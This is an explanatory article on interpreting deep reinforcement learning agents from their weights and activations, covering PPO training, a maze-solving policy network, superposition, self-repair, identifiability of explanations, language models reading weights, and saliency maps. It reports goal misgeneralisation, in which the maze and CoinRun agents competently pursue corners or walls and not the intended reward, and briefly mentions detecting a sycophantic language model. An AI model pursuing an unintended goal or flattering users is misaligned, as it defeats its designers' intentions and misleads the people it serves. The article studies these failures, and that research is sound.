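# Interpreting the decisions of deep reinforcement learning agents from their weights and activations

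## Deep reinforcement learning agents and what full access to them provides

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that has learned to choose a sequence of actions in an environment by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Engineers have trained such agents to play chess, Go and Atari games and to control robots, and they now use the same kind of training on language models that carry out tasks on computers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. They write the program that adjusts an agent's network, and the rule the trained network uses to pick actions comes out of that training. Interpretability researchers try to recover this rule from the network itself. In the most favourable case, they have every number in the network and can run it at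 will.

### A network that moves a mouse through a maze

A small, well-documented example is a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of them in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

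At each step the network receives a colour picture of the maze, 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. These pass through 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a grid and so preserve where things are in the picture. The network has about 3.5 million weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed once training ends. It outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, right, down, left and doing nothing. A program draws one action according to those probabilities, the mouse carries it out, and the network receives the next picture.

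The picture is called the *observation*. An observation can differ from the *state*, which is the complete description of the environment. For example, a robot's camera doesn't show what is behind the robot. The maze picture shows the whole maze, so here the observation and the state differ little. The *policy* is the mapping from observations to action probabilities. Textbooks write it as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. When the mouse reaches the cheese, the episode ends and the training program records a *reward* of +10.

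Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and Langosco and colleagues set it to 0.999. Cheese 20 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999²⁰, or about 9.8, and cheese 100 steps away about 9.0, so shorter routes earn a slightly higher return. The *value function* V is the expected return from a given state if the agent follows its current policy from then on. The maze network's second output, the value head, estimates V from the same convolutional layers that feed the policy.

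### How reward changes the weights

Training starts from weights that encode nothing about mazes, and at first the mouse wanders. It improves through a method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) proposed PPO as a simple way to keep each change to a policy small. PPO alternates between playing and adjusting the policy. In the playing phase, copies of the current policy run in many mazes at once, for 256 steps in each, while the program records every picture, move and reward.

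The program then scores each recorded move by its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the move turned out than the policy's average behaviour from that position. The score is built out of one-step surprises:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose the value head gives 6.0 before a move and 6.5 after it, and no reward arrives. Then δ is 0.999 × 6.5 − 6.0, or about +0.49, so the move looks better than expected. Because a good turn in a maze may lead to reward only much later, PPO also adds the δ values from the following steps, giving later ones less weight.

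In the adjusting phase the program shifts the weights so that moves with positive advantage become more probable and moves with negative advantage less so. This is what makes PPO a policy-gradient method: it follows the gradient of log π(a | o) multiplied by the advantage, averaged over the batch. One batch is a poor guide to a large change, though, so PPO adds a brake. Let ρ be the probability of a move under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

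min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits, and ε was 0.2 for the maze agent. If the old policy went left with probability 0.50 and left turned out well, the objective rises until that probability reaches 0.60 and then goes flat. If left turned out badly, the objective stops improving at 0.40. The brake matters a good deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any brake the average was −0.39, dragged below zero by one task that went very badly.

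A squared-error term trains the value head, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the mouse exploring. After three passes over the batch, the program collects a new one. The maze network trained for 200 million steps across 100,000 generated mazes.

The +10 enters this procedure only through the scores and value targets that determine which way the weights move, and is never an input to the network. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its *Spinning Up* tutorial, mentions that people in the field readily say "The policy is trying to maximize reward". That is a fair description of the training problem, but it is only a hypothesis about the trained network, because the network holds the accumulated effect of many small adjustments and no copy of the rule that produced them. The policy and the value head also share their convolutional layers, so a pattern found there may contribute more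 to the value estimate than to the choice of move.

PPO is a *model-free* method because the loop above doesn't train a network to predict the next picture. Here "model" means a model of the environment, which predicts the result of each action and the reward it brings. A *model-based* agent has such a model, either learned or supplied, and can use it to try out moves before making one. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, is given the rules of the game and uses them to search through possible continuations. Part of its decision procedure is therefore ordinary code, and a researcher can log which positions the search visited.

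The label "model-free" describes how an agent is trained and doesn't limit what its network can learn to compute. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) present evidence that a model-free agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans in its activations and acts on them. If a model-free agent looks ahead, it does so through computations encoded in its weights, and there is no search log to consult.

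Agents also differ in whether they have memory. The maze network has none, because Langosco and colleagues gave it neither a recurrent layer, which would carry numbers over from one step to the next, nor a stack of earlier frames. The same picture therefore always produces the same five probabilities. If the mouse turns left on one visit to a junction and right on another with an identical picture, the difference comes entirely from randomly drawing an action from those probabilities. The Sokoban agent is recurrent, so a researcher explaining one of its moves needs the numbers it carried into that step as well as the current observation, and the cause may lie many steps back.

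### What full access covers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) sorts access to an AI system into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Someone with all the weights may still lack the training data, source code, hyperparameters and documentation, which the paper classes separately as "outside-the-box" access.

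*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) draws the line elsewhere, and counts the source code and training procedure as part of white-box access but typically not the training data. For reinforcement learning the disagreement has consequences, because the reward function is usually a piece of that source code. On the narrower reading, which takes full access to mean the network and the means to run and alter it, the facts about the maze agent divide like this:

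| Fact about the maze agent | Does it come with full access? |
|---|---|
| Weights: about 3.5 million numbers | Yes |
| Architecture: 15 convolutional layers, policy output, value head | Yes |
| Activations in any layer, for any picture the researcher cares to draw | Yes |
| The power to change weights or activations and rerun the network | Yes |
| Reward function: +10 for reaching the cheese | Only if someone supplies it |
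| Training mazes: 100,000, all with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares | Only if someone supplies them |
| Training history: 200 million steps and the weights at earlier stages | Only if someone supplies it |

*Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular picture into an output. The weights are like a program, and the activations are like the contents of memory while the program runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) makes much the same comparison and points out that the established methods need activations, access to internal states, or both. About halfway through the maze network, one layer has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze, so a single picture produces 32,768 numbers at that layer.

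Most explanations use units larger than a single number. A *feature* is a property of the situation that the network represents, and *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as a direction in activation space that encodes an interpretable concept. If the 32,768 activations are treated as the coordinates of a point, a direction gives each activation a fixed multiplier, and the feature is present to the degree that the sum of the products is large. The maze network offers an unusually easy case, because Mini and colleagues found that one channel, number 55, has positive activations at the cheese's location. Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable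 computation on such features.

The ability to edit the network is the most distinctive thing full access provides, because it allows experiments that watching the agent does not. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged, and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often headed for the matching region of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

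Full access to an agent's weights and activations does not include the environments it was trained in. In some mazes the mouse heads for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Someone with only the weights could establish that this happens and perhaps trace how, but they would need to know about the training mazes to see the obvious reason, which is that the cheese was always near that corner during training.

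The value head estimates future reward, but a result from Langosco and colleagues suggests that it is not a reliable way to recover the missing reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The value head gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The value head was therefore wrong about the reward and a bad guide to what the policy would do.

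An outsider can recreate the missing training history of an agent this small, because the code is public and one training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. This quickly becomes less practical as systems grow.

### Three questions about one move

Suppose the mouse reaches a junction and turns left. "Why did it turn left?" can mean at least three things. We may want to know which properties of the picture would have changed the move if they had been different. We may want to know what sequence of internal operations computed a probability of 0.9 for left from the picture. Or we may want to know whether the agent's objective in turning left was to reach the cheese, to reach the corner, or whether it had no objective.

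Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A researcher may know that the position of the cheese affects the move without knowing whether the network traces a path to it or just favours moves in its general direction. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, separated similar questions in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems begun in December 2022: whether agents model their environment or rely on a bundle of learned heuristics, whether they reason explicitly about future actions, and whether they represent goals internally. Existing methods do not cover the questions evenly. Thomas Bush's overview, *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sorts them into four families, which identify the parts of an observation that matter, identify the concepts a network represents, reconstruct its computations, and collect revealing examples of behaviour.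 No family is devoted to purposes. Bush places the maze study under concepts, which treats the goal as one more thing the network represents.

Black-box testing makes some headway on all three questions. For example, moving the cheese and watching the probabilities change can show that the cheese matters. But these tests can only distinguish between explanations that the tester thought to compare. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, and its success in training could have come from responding to the colour, the shape, or both. Its preference for the colour showed only when they offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. They also acknowledge that objectives other than the ones they propose might explain the behaviour they saw. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible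 inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb about which ones are relevant.

This problem is worst when the question is how the agent computes its choice. The mazes in these experiments contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Two agents could both always take the shortest path to the cheese but compute it differently. One counts steps outward from the cheese until it reaches the mouse. The other blocks off dead ends, one after another, until a single corridor remains. Both make the same move at every junction, so no record of their moves in these mazes could tell them apart. In a maze with a loop, the counting agent would still find the shorter way round, but the other would be left with two open corridors and no way to choose between them.

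## Why complete access does not make an agent understandable

An agent could solve a maze by counting outward from the cheese or by blocking off dead ends. The two methods would leave different patterns in its activations, so inspecting the network should show which one it uses, but the patterns are hard to recognise. The network turns the picture into a move using only multiplication, addition and simple cut-offs, and a researcher could check all of that arithmetic by hand and still not know what any of it was for.

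Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this on a chip that engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated running each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip. They could record every transistor without noise for as long as they liked, and they analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists normally apply to brain recordings.

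Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any one of another 1,560 broke all three games. Some of the rest broke only a single game. Each of these does something far more basic than run a particular game, such as one part of adding two bits, which that game happens to need while loading, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightness levels, but this revealed almost nothing about what those transistors did.

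The analyses picked up real structure, including the chip's clock signal, but none produced an engineer's explanation in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle of fetching and executing instructions. The simulator would have allowed any experiment, so this result reflects the methods more than the access. But the methods were respectable, and interpretability researchers use similar ones. Unlike the chip, a trained network also has no designer who could check their explanations.

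### More numbers than the task needs

Over a 100-step episode, the maze layer with 32,768 activations per picture produces about 3.3 million numbers. This counts only one layer, and the whole network is small enough to run on a phone.

Recording these numbers is much easier than testing them. If the network can run a thousand times a second, switching off each activation once on one picture takes 33 seconds, switching off every pair takes about six days, and switching off every triple takes about 186 years. The convolutional structure reduces the work a good deal because each channel applies the same filter everywhere, so someone who works out what a channel does at one square has mostly worked it out for all 256. Even so, researchers still have to guess where to look.

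A simple task does not necessarily produce a simple network. Norton (2026) tested something close to this on Atari games in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Pong can be described by roughly five numbers, the positions and velocities of a ball and two paddles. Norton trained Pong agents with PPO and looked at a layer of 64 neurons just after the convolutional layers. When training adjusted the whole network, between 58 and 64 of those neurons were active. When Norton froze the convolutional layers at their random starting values and trained only the later layers, some agents solved a version of Pong without randomness using between one and three of the 64 neurons.

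A neuron counts as active here if its average activation is above 0.01, so 64 active neurons need not all matter equally. Norton estimated that activity in the next layer, which also has 64 neurons, mostly occupies about 12 independent directions in the two best fully trained agents. A researcher who inspects that layer neuron by neuron therefore sees 64 signals that overlap heavily. The sparse agents were easier to interpret but less skilled. In one with three active neurons, Norton could separate the neurons that distinguish between actions from those that encode the value estimate. On a harder version of Pong, in which the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, frozen agents with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, against 20.6 for the best fully trained agent.

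### Superposition

Overlap becomes a deeper problem when a layer carries more features than it has neurons. Take a layer of two neurons that has to represent three features, say "cheese to the left", "wall ahead" and "dead end nearby". Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

f₁ = (1, 0)

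f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's two activations are the sum x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each feature leaks into the others:

reading₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
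| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the scheme recovers it exactly, because a cut-off at zero removes the two readings of −0.5. With two present, both are read at half strength. With all three present, they cancel, and the layer's output is the same as for an empty scene.

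How much features that share neurons interfere with each other depends on how often they occur together. If each of three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any occurs. A network with room for two features can therefore represent the third as well, if it tolerates occasional errors. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data. The networks represented extra features in this way when features were rare, but kept only the most useful ones when features were common. Larger layers can fit more extra features per neuron with little interference, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

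Neuron 1 in the table responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to two. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, two ideas that people often confuse. Two features in two neurons can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons are then polysemantic because each responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes separates them cleanly. When two neurons represent three features in superposition, no rotation can separate the features this way.

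The weights contain no labels for the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and don't show how many there are. Finding them requires an assumption, usually that only a few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders are based on this assumption.

### Parts that cover for one another

Switching off part of a network and watching what changes is a natural way to test what that part does, but it can give the wrong answer when the network has a backup. If part A normally locates the cheese and part B takes over only when A is off, removing either one alone doesn't change the mouse's move. Tested separately, both parts seem useless, even though the mouse can't find the cheese without at least one of them.

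*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, did most of the copying of the right name. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because heads that had contributed little before now copied the name instead.

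In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that the same thing happens with whole layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later one compensated. This happened even though their models were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found that the repair is usually partial, varies a lot from one text to another, and sometimes overshoots. One cause they identified is a step near the output that rescales the activations according to their overall size, so removing a large contribution makes all the others count for more. This step alone could restore up to about 30% of a removed head's direct contribution.

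The maze network has no attention heads, but several of its channels track the cheese, so at least the simpler problem of duplicated information arises there too. With full access, a researcher can get around some of this by removing A while holding every later part at the value it had on the ordinary run, which shows what A was contributing directly. This addresses a narrower question than the original one, because it measures A's part in a computation that the network would not carry out if A were missing.

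### The agent's actions change its next observation

An agent's move determines the next picture it receives, which determines its next move, whereas an image classifier is finished once it gives an answer. Any behavior that takes more than one step is therefore caused partly by things outside the network.

If a memoryless policy favours "right" on one square of a maze and "left" on the square to its right, the mouse it controls will move back and forth between them for a long time. A researcher could fully explain each move and still find nothing in the network that represents going back and forth, because that behaviour results from the policy and the maze together.

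The loop also makes it hard to compare runs with and without an edit. Suppose a researcher edits one activation at step 3 and the mouse turns left instead of right. From step 4 on, the mouse is in a different place and the network receives different pictures, so nearly every activation differs from the unedited run. Some of that difference comes directly from the edit and some from the mouse's new position. The researcher can replay the original pictures whatever the network chooses, which isolates the edit's effect on each decision but no longer shows how the mouse would behave. Letting the maze respond shows real behaviour but mixes the two causes. Chance adds further differences between runs. If the favoured action has a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, the mouse follows the favoured route throughout in only about 12% of runs, so even two runs of the unedited agent usually differ.

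Norton's experiments show how an agent's performance also depends on its environment. Norton took three Breakout agents with frozen convolutional layers, trained in a version of the game without randomness, and ran them in a version that repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. For each agent, the number of active neurons changed by at most four while the reward fell by between 41% and 93%, so a list of the active neurons would not have revealed the drop in performance.

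Memory makes the causes of an agent's decisions harder to identify. The Sokoban agent from the previous section carries activations from step to step, but the board also preserves the effects of its earlier moves, since a box it pushed ten moves ago may still be where it left it. If the agent now walks to the far side of that box, it may be following a plan held in its recurrent activations, or it may be working out a new plan from the current board. A snapshot of the activations at the moment of the move would not distinguish these explanations, but resetting the memory while leaving the board unchanged would help.

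### Several explanations can fit the same network

The obstacles described so far make the right explanation hard to find. Work from 2025 suggests that the usual tests may not even identify one explanation as right.

The function XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to subtract "a and b" from "a or b", and another is to add "a but not b" to "b but not a". A network could compute these four expressions in four hidden units, average the results of the two methods, and output true whenever the average exceeds 0.25. When XOR is true, each method contributes 0.5 to the average, so either half of the network still gives the right answer on every input if the other half is deleted. A researcher who looks for a small set of parts that reproduces the behaviour will find one half, stop there, and be unaware of the other.

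Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, asked how often explanations are *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence allows only one. They trained small networks on Boolean functions like XOR, so that a program could list every candidate explanation. They tried the field's two main strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to start with an algorithm and then look for where the network implements it. Neither gave a unique explanation. For one small XOR network, dozens of circuits reproduced the function without error, and a single circuit could have hundreds of interpretations in terms of logic gates. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm matched it in several places.

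These are tiny networks on artificial tasks, and a richer task might rule out more of the candidate explanations. The researchers also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or steer an agent might be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Uniqueness matters much more for determining whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner, because two explanations that agree on every tested maze may disagree on the next one.

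Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger conclusion from different assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They examined *causal abstraction*, a demanding standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. To test for it, a researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, replaces the activations that stand for one variable with values from a run on another input, and checks that the output changes just as the algorithm's would if that variable were changed in the same way. Researchers usually require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, every network can be mapped to every algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any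 possible output.

If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain everything about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and write back whatever activations produce the required output, so the map itself implements the algorithm. The team demonstrated this with the Mary-and-John task on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and their maps passed the test 100% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply in the same way to claims that use a linear map, but it does mean that those claims depend on a prior belief that networks store their variables in a simple form, which the causal test can't establish.

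A third difficulty is that finding an explanation can take too much computation, even if a best one exists and everyone agrees on what would count as one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find various kinds of circuits in multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. One such problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same output on a particular input. A layer of 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion subsets. They proved that this problem and many like it are intractable in the worst case, meaning that no method can solve them efficiently for every network unless some very widely held beliefs in computer science are false. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still, and many of these problems remain intractable even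 if an approximate answer is enough.

The "worst case" qualification matters because trained networks may be much easier to analyse than the ones a proof has to allow for. The paper also identifies some easy problems, such as finding a circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A quick way to find one is to delete neurons in any order until the behaviour breaks, then restore the last one deleted. This is useful for someone who wants a point at which to intervene, but the circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

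All three results rest on the assumption that researchers know what kind of thing they are looking for. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field lacks even a clear account of what a network's units of computation are, a question the writer considered an implementation detail when starting the essay.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

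A capable enough reader may be able to interpret an agent from its weights without running experiments. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could do something like this, including naming the game that a small policy network had learned to play. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a reply from November 2026, points out that their prompt told the model what each input channel stood for (the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles), which is a large hint. Takehi and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could once it had seen the models' attention patterns.

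The reply tests a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, with no such hints. Nazmus Sakib Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and pasted each one into a prompt as plain text. Claude had no tools and could not run the network. It did well at local arithmetic. It inferred from stored statistics that one network had been trained for about three updates, and the true number was three. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, vehicles and animals, and it named the dataset with 90% confidence.

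Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Claude still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it had assigned names in the dataset's usual order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network performed no better than chance, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10 again, at 45%. It gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and gave the name "frog" to the output favoured by a feature that fires most on trees.

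These are mostly single runs with one model, and withholding all tools is a severe handicap that no auditor would accept. Language models fine-tuned to read weights have simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy when they used code for the calculations. The experiment is still a useful warning about explanations that merely sound right, because anyone who checked only the unaltered CIFAR-10 networks would have concluded that Claude understood them.

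### The case that neurons are legible after all

Much of the pessimism about reading networks rests on the belief that individual neurons mix unrelated features. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that belief but withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its own founding examples.

The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard interpretation, that the neuron represents two unrelated features. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. *推翻一切！* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round faces,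 balls and wheels suppress it. The V-shape interpretation is better than a relabelling after the fact, because the old interpretation gives no reason to expect a response to fireboats.

Cammarata claims that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated features result from what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends its original function step by step. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. According to Gao, he shrank one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition should have made those ten neurons represent unrelated features. Instead, each covered a broader category, such as one neuron for curves and rings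 where there had been separate detectors for ten angles.

Cammarata's headline figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in a language model by its most generous measure. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Cammarata says the exact figure depends on what counts as one thing.

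Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since supplied firmer evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The two questions seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually means changing many neurons. Most of those neurons did represent something related to the fact, but the problem of distributed, overlapping parts remains.

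*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests neuron descriptions on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used a short description of each neuron to predict whether that neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was easier than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

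They also report that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they measured raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 models, with the same limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If even 2% of those lacked an explanation, more than 5,000 of the neurons used for a single word would be unexplained.

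Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would give outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports Nanda's objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

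Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing that a neuron detects V shapes is like knowing what one transistor does, and the behaviour of each of the 3,510 transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip was already known. It doesn't explain what the later layers do with the V shape. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claim too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's objection still seems too strong, because if neurons are legible, researchers can start without guessing at hidden directions. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network like the maze agent's, so there is some reason to hope that the agent's neurons are legible too. The 90% figure has not yet been independently checked, but inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to check it.

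## Reading what an agent sees and represents

Even if researchers could interpret every neuron in an agent, they would still have to find the ones that matter to a particular move. The easiest place to start is the input, by finding which parts of the picture affect the output and which properties of the scene the network computes from them.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an observation, brightest where a change to the pixels would most change the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring the effect on the policy:

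I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so I′ is the current frame blurred only around pixel (i, j). Here π stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities in its last step.

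Suppose the logits for left, right and stay are (2, 1, 0), and smudging the ball changes them to (1, 2, 0). Then S at the ball is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Smudging an empty corner might give (2, 1.1, 0), so S there is only 0.005. Computing S at every fifth pixel across and down produces the map. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. A small drawback is that a smudge that raises all three logits by 1 gives an S of 1.5, even though the action probabilities don't change.

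Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three Atari games and added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's next move. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. The researchers could not tell the hint agents from the controls by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the added pixels only for the hint agents. They also showed videos of a hint agent and a control agent playing Breakout to 31 students. Without saliency maps, 48% thought the hint agent had the more robust strategy and 36% chose the control. With the maps, 26% chose the hint agent and 58% chose the control.

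Saliency maps are harder to use when nobody knows beforehand what the agent has learned. One Pong agent won with a shot that the game's built-in opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map was bright on the agent's paddle and dark on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but the map doesn't test it, whereas making the opponent less predictable would.

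In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps in 11 papers, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They then ran such experiments themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could set the positions of objects and the score directly. This let them create legitimate positions, such as a wall of bricks shifted to the left, rather than images that never occur in real play, such as a smudged ball.

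Atrey and colleagues first examined a popular story about Breakout, where strong players cut a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. Saliency maps are bright around a half-finished tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. When they slid the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

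The other two cases came from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies close to the player more than distant ones, but distance and saliency had no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames. When the experimenters moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies. The maps also highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Freezing the score, randomising it or making it count down changed the agent's performance by different amounts, but saliency on the score changed over time in nearly the same way in each case.

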